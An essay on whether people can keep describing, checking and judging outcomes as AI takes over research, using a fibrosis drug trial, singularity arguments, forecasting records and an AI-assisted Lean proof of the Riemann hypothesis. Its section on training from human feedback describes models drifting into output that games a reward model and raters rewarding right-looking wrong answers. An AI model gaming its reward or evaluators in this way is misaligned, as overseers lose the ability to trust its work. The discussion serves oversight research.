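# Keeping the Human Ability to Describe and Judge Outcomes Through a Technological Transition

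## What would people have to keep, and through what change?

Keeping human judgement through a technological transition is a problem in AI safety and AI governance. If machines come to do most of the world's thinking and deciding, people may lose the ability to say what is happening, why, and whether it is good. Without that ability, they could not choose good outcomes or notice that they had lost them. Computer scientists work on part of the problem by looking for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that no person can judge unaided. Philosophers work on another part by asking whether today's human concepts and values would still fit the resulting world.

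A transition here is a period in which technology changes who or what does most of that thinking and deciding. AI is the technology now under discussion. Since 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It found that most people misread the definition, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar. The introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes the change more exactly, as a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce.

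Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing, and argues that no past case was strictly a singularity, a break beyond which ordinary foresight and control fail. New norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. This gives some comfort, but people built those institutions using the abilities to describe and judge outcomes that are now in question. For example, a nineteenth-century factory inspector could walk through a mill and see what the looms did to the workers.

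By late 2026 the change is well under way in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave that estimate as their main reason to expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The transition need not be a single event. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI will probably have changed much of the world before its biggest challenges arrive. If so, people would meet those challenges with institutions and habits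 of judgement that AI had already altered.

### Five abilities

People use "understanding" the future to mean at least five different abilities. Describing is giving a true account, in terms a person can use, of what is or would be the case. Predicting is saying in advance what will happen. Checking is establishing that a claim or a piece of work is correct, with or without knowing why. Explaining is saying why something is so, well enough to answer new questions about it. Evaluating is judging how good or bad an outcome is.

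A new medicine shows how the ability to judge an outcome can be separate from the ability to produce it. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that an AI system chose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and that AI methods then generated a molecule to block it. They took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial that followed, in which 71 adults in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The trial measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by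 98.4 millilitres in the group on the 60-milligram dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

Those figures are averages that describe groups of about 18 people, and nobody can predict from them how a particular patient will be breathing next year. Prediction can also be possible without description. A forecasting program might predict that patient's lung capacity correctly even if no doctor could say what had changed in the tissue.

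People can check whether a drug works without knowing how it works. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so a large enough difference between the groups is evidence that the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work, and a US labelling rule for older prescription drugs, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires the label to state when the mode of action is unknown. Even a plausible explanation still has to be tested. TNIK gathers several of the signals that drive scarring, so there was a plausible explanation of why blocking it should help before any patient took the drug. Earlier targets for this disease also had plausible explanations, but the developers' own paper opens by noting that those targets failed to yield effective treatments. Rentosertib has so far passed only part of its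 testing. The trial was designed to test safety and tolerability in a small number of people, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* still treats the drug's efficacy as something to confirm.

People also have to judge whether a gain of 98.4 millilitres is good. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares it with a threshold of about 80 millilitres, the smallest change that clinicians count as mattering to a patient. That threshold could not come from the trial, because it depends on a view of what easier breathing is worth. Weighing the gain against the liver trouble, diarrhoea and low potassium that a few participants had also depends on such a view. A patient who knows no pharmacology can say that climbing the stairs without stopping would be good, even if they can't check whether this drug will make that possible.

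People have some of each of the five abilities with rentosertib. Chemists can say which part of the TNIK molecule the drug bonds to and which pocket it fills. Suppose instead that an AI system delivered a pill that worked through dozens of interacting pathways and fit no scheme that biologists use. Doctors could still run the trial, and patients could still report whether they breathed more easily. But people would have no explanation of how the pill worked, so they would lose much of their ability to predict what happens when a patient starts a second medicine.

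### A division from mathematics

Mathematicians have already had to draw distinctions of this kind. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) divides mathematical inquiry into knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out. It appeared five days after the announcement that a mathematician and an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Hadari and Koberda distinguish knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out, but do not rank them. Knowledge is the body of results available to the community, together with the arguments and evidence that support them. Understanding is a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together, clear enough that a person can put questions to it. Making sense works on a larger scale and usually more slowly. It fits whole theories into a wider picture and changes that picture in the process, as happened in geometry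 when mathematicians had to make room for spaces that break Euclid's rule about parallel lines. Figuring out means finding the language and concepts that make a disordered situation intelligible. Hadari and Koberda's example is a seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which opened a research programme that still continues.

The essay ties these to an older scheme by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as a set of five components,

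P = (L, S, R, Q, M),

where L is the language and concepts in use, S the accepted statements, R the accepted forms of reasoning, Q the questions that the community thinks important, and M its standards and aims. Knowledge is roughly S with the support of R. Understanding concerns the way R and L fit together, while making sense can change L, Q and M themselves. The notation lets Hadari and Koberda say compactly what AI had and had not done by November 2026: much of its visible output had enlarged S, without comparably visible changes to the other components they single out, L, Q and M.

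The four dimensions only partly match the five abilities. Knowledge covers describing and checking, since it consists of statements and the grounds for accepting them. Understanding is close to explaining, because being able to question a body of ideas is nearly the same skill as being able to answer new questions about it. Making sense and figuring out are more basic. They supply the terms in which anyone can describe anything, so a community that lost them might still certify individual statements but be unable to say what those statements mean together. Predicting has no counterpart, because theorems are not events. Evaluating has a partial counterpart, since Q and M contain judgements about which questions deserve work and what makes a proof acceptable. Outside mathematics, evaluating also requires judging whether an outcome is good for the people who live with it, which Q and M do not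 cover.

### What would count as keeping an ability

Retention means people still have these abilities after the transition, either alone or with instruments they have good reason to trust. How demanding this is depends on who must have the abilities, with what help, and how soon.

No single patient, chemist or statistician can check rentosertib from end to end, so if each person had to be able to describe and judge outcomes, the ability would already be lost. It makes more sense to expect this ability of a community, and Hadari and Koberda allow that a community may hold understanding collectively. But when only a few dozen specialists can follow a piece of work, everyone else keeps the ability only by trusting them, so at least the description of the outcome has to reach the people who decide.

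Requiring people to judge outcomes unaided would be just as hopeless, since nobody can see a protein with the naked eye. Hadari and Koberda ask for epistemic self-governance, which they distinguish from independence and define as "the ability to govern one's own epistemic dependencies". In their view, a community that relies entirely on systems it cannot question, scrutinise, replace or govern has lost a form of autonomy, even if the systems are extremely reliable. This standard is stricter than a good track record. A thermometer easily meets it, because anyone can compare it with another that works on a different principle. An AI adviser might have an excellent record and still fail if only a near copy of itself can verify its answers.

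Time matters as much as help. Hadari and Koberda add a term, κ, to Kitcher's scheme for a community's cognitive and computational capacities, and they separate the concepts a community can reach within a fixed period from those it could reach with unlimited time. The unlimited case may be enough for a historian, but anyone who has to intervene needs an explanation in time to act, and even a sound one is of no use in making a decision if it arrives ten years later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work.

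The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined partial retention in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story that *Nature* published in June 2000. It is written as a journal editorial from a future in which "metahumans", people given a gene therapy before birth, do the science. They share results by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot use, so human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Nobody has sent the editors a report of original research for 25 years. Human scientists have turned to interpretation instead. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to work out the physics behind them, and point detectors at a metahuman collider under the Gobi Desert.

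In the story, people keep several of the five abilities, but only partially and after a delay. They can still check some metahuman work, since experiments have confirmed one interpretation of metahuman research in genetics, but the papers involved are a decade old. They describe the collider using a neutrino detector that is itself a metahuman device, and they have to trust it because they cannot explain how it works. The ability to evaluate survives best. The writer of the editorial knows what humans might want, a therapy that would raise an ordinary mind by steps to the metahuman level, and suspects that metahumans would never think to look for it. Chiang's humans can tolerate the delay because they are not competing with the metahumans or in danger of extinction, but people who had to supervise the metahumans could not.

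### Where human judgement enters the machine

Human judgement also goes into making present AI systems. Developers make a language model by training a network of adjustable numbers on a very large body of text. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program shifts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. But a plausible continuation may not be helpful or true, and nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness or truth.

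So developers turn to ratings. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train another network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on people's ability to tell good output from bad, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that people can often recognise good output when they see it. But the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that if training relies on it too heavily, the language model drifts into nonsense that still scores well. To prevent this, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's output moves away from what it was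 before this stage.

The penalty limits the damage from a reward model that misjudges answers, but not from raters who misjudge them. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) presents this problem as a graph. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge does not rise with it. Somewhere past the point where the two lines cross, training on ratings starts to fail.

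Beyond that point, raters err in two directions. They may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* raises this concern, since it would train the model away from work better than the raters' own. Or they may reward a wrong answer that looks right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on hard tasks with no clear test of success, "human approval does not indicate correctness". Wrongful approval is probably the more dangerous error. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), citing work by Egashira and colleagues, reports that systematically rejecting good answers tends to delay learning, whereas approving an exploitable pattern of bad ones can leave a model stuck at a poor level or make its training collapse. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so it does not favour right answers over right-looking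 ones when both earn the same. It is hard to say how often raters are already in this position, because most of the major papers on the method give no figure for how far the raters agreed with one another, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*.

In mathematics and programming, developers can partly do without raters because a program can test the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, links the rapid gains in those fields to such automatic checks. It also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task with no such check, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Where no automatic check exists, developers can have models grade other models. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*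 lists biases in such judges, including a bias towards their own output, and adds that a vote among a model's answers can entrench a wrong answer that was popular at the start.

Researchers are developing three families of tools for work that people cannot judge unaided. Scalable oversight gives the human supervisor help, usually from other AI systems. Its aim, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes it, is to get a reliable training signal from supervisors less capable than the system they supervise. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, to find out what it represents and how it computes without having to trust its answers. Measurement tests AI systems on tasks and turns the results into figures that people can follow, such as the "time horizon" of Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), which is the time people typically need for tasks that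 a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

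## Does greater intelligence put the future beyond human description?

According to the event horizon thesis, people cannot foresee or describe what follows the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The thesis is named after the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that no light from inside can cross. If people could say nothing true about a world run by superhuman minds, oversight, interpretability and measurement would be of little use.

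Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, ran into the difficulty while writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with his recollection that he never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell had rejected his attempt at something similar, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

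In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) later turned the writer's difficulty into a claim about history. He expected technology to produce entities of greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those entities could design still more intelligent successors, faster each time, until the world reached a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice this, because their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

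How well people could understand the future depends on the kind of mind that shapes it. Vinge calls a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman. Given enough time, people could in principle follow what such a mind had done. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks whether a thousand years of doggy living, by a dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. If people are to the new minds as dogs are to people, extra time will not help people understand them. Five years later, in *Singularity*, a reply to critics, Vinge (1998) claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he admitted that he enjoyed speculating about what would follow.

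### The argument from prediction

A stricter argument than the dog analogy appears in a short classification of views that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The accelerating-change school's core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological change, and its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The intelligence-explosion school's core claim is that smarter minds will build smarter minds, and its strong claim is that this process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. The event horizon school's core claim is that the future will be far stranger than most science fiction, and its strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence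 is absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to describe 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

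1. Suppose a person could predict every move that Deep Blue would make.
2. That person could play the same moves in the same positions.
3. So that person would play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than that person.
5. So the person cannot predict every move that Deep Blue would make.

The argument is valid, but only within limits. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a bright child already knows the best moves, so a superintelligence could not find better ones. A reader commenting on the same entry points out that someone with a pencil and enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program line by line and arrive at its next move. This would take far too long to be useful, so the argument has to mean prediction without a machine and in time to matter. It also applies only where success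 depends entirely on choosing well, since a spectator who can predict a sprinter's every stride may still be too slow to win the race.

Even with those limits, the conclusion is much weaker than the strong claim. It rules out predicting every move, but a beginner can still predict many of a grandmaster's recaptures. None of the five steps concerns how the game will end.

### Surer of the result than of the moves

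As an opponent gets stronger, people become less confident about which moves it will make but more confident that it will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its exact moves once they had made it stronger than themselves, but they still knew that it would steer towards winning positions.

Chess ratings put numbers on the second half of this. The Elo system turns the difference *d* between two players' ratings into an expected score for the stronger one:

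E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In an expected score, a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. When a club player rated 1,600 faces an opponent rated 2,000, the gap is 400, so the opponent's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Against an opponent rated 2,400, the gap is 800 and the opponent's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. This is not quite the chance of winning, since 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games also average 0.99. The club player will probably find the second opponent's moves harder to guess, since more of them depend on things she does not see, but she should be more confident that she will lose.

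A club chess player facing Deep Blue can know little about each move it will make and still know a lot about where the moves lead. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, the player writes down how likely she thinks each of Deep Blue's legal moves is. If there are 20 and she has no idea, she can give each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using her percentages as the probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to beat her easily and does not expect that of RandomBlue.

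If Deep Blue plays a move that she thought unlikely, she should suppose that it found something she missed, and expect to lose sooner, but if RandomBlue does so, the random draw has probably picked a bad move. She cannot work out the result from the move probabilities, because nobody could trace all the sequences of play that follow from them. She is confident of the result because she knows that Deep Blue plays to win and how well it plays.

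### What chess has and a society lacks

The club player's forecast depends on three conditions that always hold in chess. She knows her opponent's goal, she can describe what counts as winning, and the rules will not change during the game.

Of these, knowledge of a system's goals carries over best to more intelligent systems. An argument on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, is that someone who can predict a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, by whatever method. But while Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, developers shape a language model's behaviour through training and then have to find out what it pursues. People can still infer something about a system whose goals they don't know. In an example from Arbital, people who find a giant alien machine could guess from its superconducting cables that it moves electrical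 energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy is for.

A society is harder to predict than any single machine because it has many goals at once and often ends up somewhere that nobody was aiming for. Competition between strong minds makes prediction harder still, as the Elo formula implies. The club player was sure of the result because of the gap in ratings. If two programs with equal ratings, both far above any human's, play each other, the gap is zero and each has an expected score of 0.5. A human spectator cannot predict the moves or the winner. Making all the competitors more intelligent therefore does not make the outcome more certain. One dominant system with a known goal would be easier to predict than several competing ones, and this is a reason to want one, though an uncomfortable one.

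Checkmate also has only partial counterparts in society. Anyone who knows the rules of chess, even a child, can look at the final position of a superhuman game and see that the king has no escape, though they may be unable to explain why the winning plan worked. For a society, people can state some conditions now and check them later, such as whether humans are alive, how long they live, and whether they can leave a place they dislike. But "going well" has no such definition, and the concepts people use to value outcomes may change in the meantime.

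The closed rules of chess matter most for description, because they fix the board at 64 squares and the pieces at six kinds, however skilled the players are. A novice can therefore write down, in one line of standard notation, any position that any program will ever reach. New technology adds new kinds of things to society, and only the notation of physics would certainly still cover them all. A citizen would learn nothing useful from a list of particles and their positions.

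### Limits on any mind

Physics can at least rule out some futures. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects comments that the economist Robin Hanson invited on Vinge's idea, and several of them dispute the claim that nothing can be known. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even a dominant AI could not expect to send signals faster than light, since that would allow messages into the past. It also could not write a program that classifies all topological spaces, because no such program can exist. Nielsen's most telling example dates from 1982, when two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can evidently discover what future technologies will be unable to do without knowing what those technologies are.

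Competition may be a further constraint. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the same collection that if several independent agents compete after the transition, economic reasoning should make some of their behaviour predictable. Max More, another contributor, doubted that the change could be abrupt, since even a very fast mind would have to run experiments, wait for the results and win other people's cooperation. But Yudkowsky questioned in his own contribution whether the future would contain conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent, without which there would be no competition to reason about. His views were much more apocalyptic then than in 2007. Physical limits are more certain, but they are little help in choosing between futures, since a world in which people thrive and a world with no people would both obey relativity.

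Bostrom hoped to predict more about the future by considering values. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and those values will largely determine what the world becomes. One could then list the plausible values and predict that history will follow one of a few paths. He also saw that such a prediction could be correct and still describe very little. If the machine set out to maximise pleasure, people might correctly predict a universe with as much pleasure in it as possible without knowing what that universe would physically consist of or what living in it would feel like.

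Vinge had written that people might be to posthumans as goldfish are to people. Hanson replied that a creature isn't always incomprehensible to less intelligent ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, but humans have general language and can take in ideas they could never have come up with. Groups of people also understand things that no one member does. Hanson expected the future to be gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has been, with no sharp limit beyond which they can foresee nothing.

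This is probably the best reply to the dog analogy, but it establishes less than it seems to. Another contributor to the collection argued that people can in effect carry out any computation, so a patient person could understand anything a higher mind did, "given time and data". But after years of arithmetic, the pencil-and-paper chess player would know Deep Blue's next move and might still have no idea why it was good. A person can follow every step without gaining an account they can use, and there may not be years to spare. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Finney (1998) made the more modest claim that people may be as ants to the new intelligences, but that ants do successfully predict some of what humans do. Ants can do this even though they cannot describe a human being at all.

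### Outcomes nobody has conceived

People forecasting a technological transition cannot list every possible outcome, as they could for the roll of a die. They have not thought of some outcomes at all, and have thought of others only in outline. This condition is called unawareness. A forecaster cannot give an outcome its own probability if nobody has thought of it, and can at most include it under a heading such as "something else".

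In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) concludes from this that impartial altruists, who want to do what is best for everyone affected, however distant in space or time, cannot justify preferring any action to another on impartial grounds. His argument has three premises. First, to justify such a preference, an altruist needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would rank the preferred action higher. Second, if her grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect any particular ranking. Third, her grasp of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse. On his view, honesty and compassion can still guide her.

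Suppose a policy has a 90 per cent chance of outcomes that people understand, worth 10 units of value on average, and a 10 per cent chance of "something else", worth *v*. Its expected value is 9 + 0.1*v*. If *v* could reasonably be anything from −50 to +50, the expected value lies between 4 and 14, so the policy is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. If *v* could be anything from −200 to +200, the expected value lies between −11 and +29, and whether the policy is better than doing nothing depends on a number that nobody has any basis for choosing. DiGiovanni claims that large-scale efforts to improve the future fall into the second case, while most everyday choices roughly fit the first.

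DiGiovanni's essay collects the published objections and answers them. One is that unknown consequences should cancel out, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance is no reason to think the good and bad consequences balance exactly, and that discovering one new consequence would change what we believed about the rest. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think unawareness is no worse in principle than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and still have to make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify what they are trading off.

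Richard Ngo raises an objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that people face unforeseen possibilities in every real decision, including ones where nobody thinks them clueless. DiGiovanni answers with a threshold, saying that judgement fails when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the example, the threshold is *v* = −90, where the expected value reaches zero. Anyone applying it has to decide whether −90 is a reasonable value for something she has not thought of. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply on the same forum, takes up this weakness, arguing that it is unclear where adequate understanding ends and excessive coarseness begins. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* grants that unawareness is a serious problem but recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions, without trying to add up all the welfare in the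 cosmos.

Much of DiGiovanni's argument can still apply to the question of description without its conclusion about altruism. Someone choosing a policy for the next five years needs some idea of what might happen, even though she doesn't need to know the total value of the universe. No method of assigning probabilities will supply the possible outcomes she hasn't thought of.

People can later describe things they couldn't have conceived of beforehand. Nobody in 1850 could have given a probability to junk email, but a ten-year-old can now explain what it is. People extend their vocabulary as new things appear, provided this happens slowly enough. In later notes to his essay, Vinge distinguishes a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more than a century, from a "hard" one, in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours. People could revise their list of outcomes many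 times during a soft takeoff, but in a hard one they would have to use the list they started with.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts of AI progress give some evidence of how well people see ahead during the transition. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored a year and a half of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

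Benjamin Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check. His forecast was bolder than most, but the score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of the rank of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

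Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at another survey and found that its median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario. They put actual progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 per cent, and found most of their qualitative predictions on schedule. By Todd's account, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total output.

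Todd traces his errors to ordinary causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he was unsure whether that would last, he assumed a rate between the old and new ones. Misjudging the rate of progress doesn't suggest that the future is beyond human description. Still, people who were unsure of the rate over 18 months should not be confident about how far progress will have gone in ten years.

Machines may take over some of the predicting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes, a little more cautiously, that the results fit parity better than a clear lead. AI progress remains an exception. Scott Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026,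 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

People who want to choose an outcome also need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander says that when the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on unconditional ones. Researchers are now studying the difference with a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, as they cannot with a real society.

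Every forecast in these scores answered a question written in advance, with a rule for settling the answer. Forecasters could be years out about FrontierMath because they knew what a score of 94 per cent would be. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that people predict the speed of AI badly, but it can't show how well they would describe a future they had not imagined, because nobody can write a question about an outcome that nobody has conceived. The researchers surveyed in 2024 knew what event they were dating, though their median date now looks almost three decades too late. Their forecast did not cover what ideas such a solution would contain, or whether mathematicians would be able to follow them.

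## What did people learn when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Many mathematicians regarded this as the most important open problem in mathematics. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035, according to a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People established within a day that the proof was correct, but two weeks later nobody had written a full explanation of why the theorem is true. The case therefore separates checking a result from explaining it more cleanly than a drug trial can.

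The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 after studying the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. The function equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which places them on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by no more than about 550, and it gives a limit of the same kind for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

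Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The files held about 17 million lines, probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He published no paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs. His note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and that figure was reported around the world. Three days later he apologised and said it was a joke, as Imperatrice reported in *« C'était une blague »* (2026). He also admitted that his code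 was full of rubbish.

### How people checked it within a day

A Lean proof can be correct even if there is rubbish in the code. The theorem's statement specifies what counts as a proof, and the proof has to meet that specification. Checking a proof doesn't require anyone to understand prime numbers. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step obeys fixed rules of logic. A separate command lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, and here it listed only the three standard ones.

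Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof produced by AI. On 21 November the people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, answered all four in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge had used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
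2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Someone could redefine a term deep in the files so that an easy theorem carried a famous name. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. For two of the checkers there is also a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get past them.

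Repeating the checks takes a large computer but not much time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, and a log of each check. One checker took 28 minutes using 80 threads, and another took just over three minutes using 64. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude to run these checks, but the checking programs produced the verdicts, and anyone can run them without Claude. By Hadari and Koberda's standard, people can govern this dependence on machines because they can inspect a checker, replace it, or compare it with another that works differently.

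The checkers' result also doesn't depend on whether the intermediate steps mean anything. A critic named Nielsen read down from the main theorem and found that the files define a geometric condition as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the files contained no proof. Schiller tested this by compiling the whole archive and tracing the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the main theorem depends on (*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, 2026). The trivial condition was among them, as Nielsen had said.

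Eryk Schiller, an engineer in Geneva, uses a small example to show why this doesn't matter. If a certificate for the number 5 has two entries, one trivially true and one proving that 5 = 2 + 3, the first adds nothing, but the second still proves its equation. In Alpöge's files, the proof passes the trivial condition from step to step, and Schiller found no step that extracted information from it. He could therefore answer the logical objection, though he said he had not identified how the proof works mathematically.

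### The lines a person has to read

A person has to read the formal statement, because no program can establish that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement for the five theorems in the release, which also cover a generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. The line for the hypothesis itself means that every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even number.

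Without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 is not on the line. The clause about 1 was missing when the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a formal statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the danger. If that value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unconnected with primes. A different mistake could have made the statement trivially true, and every checker would have accepted a proof of it.

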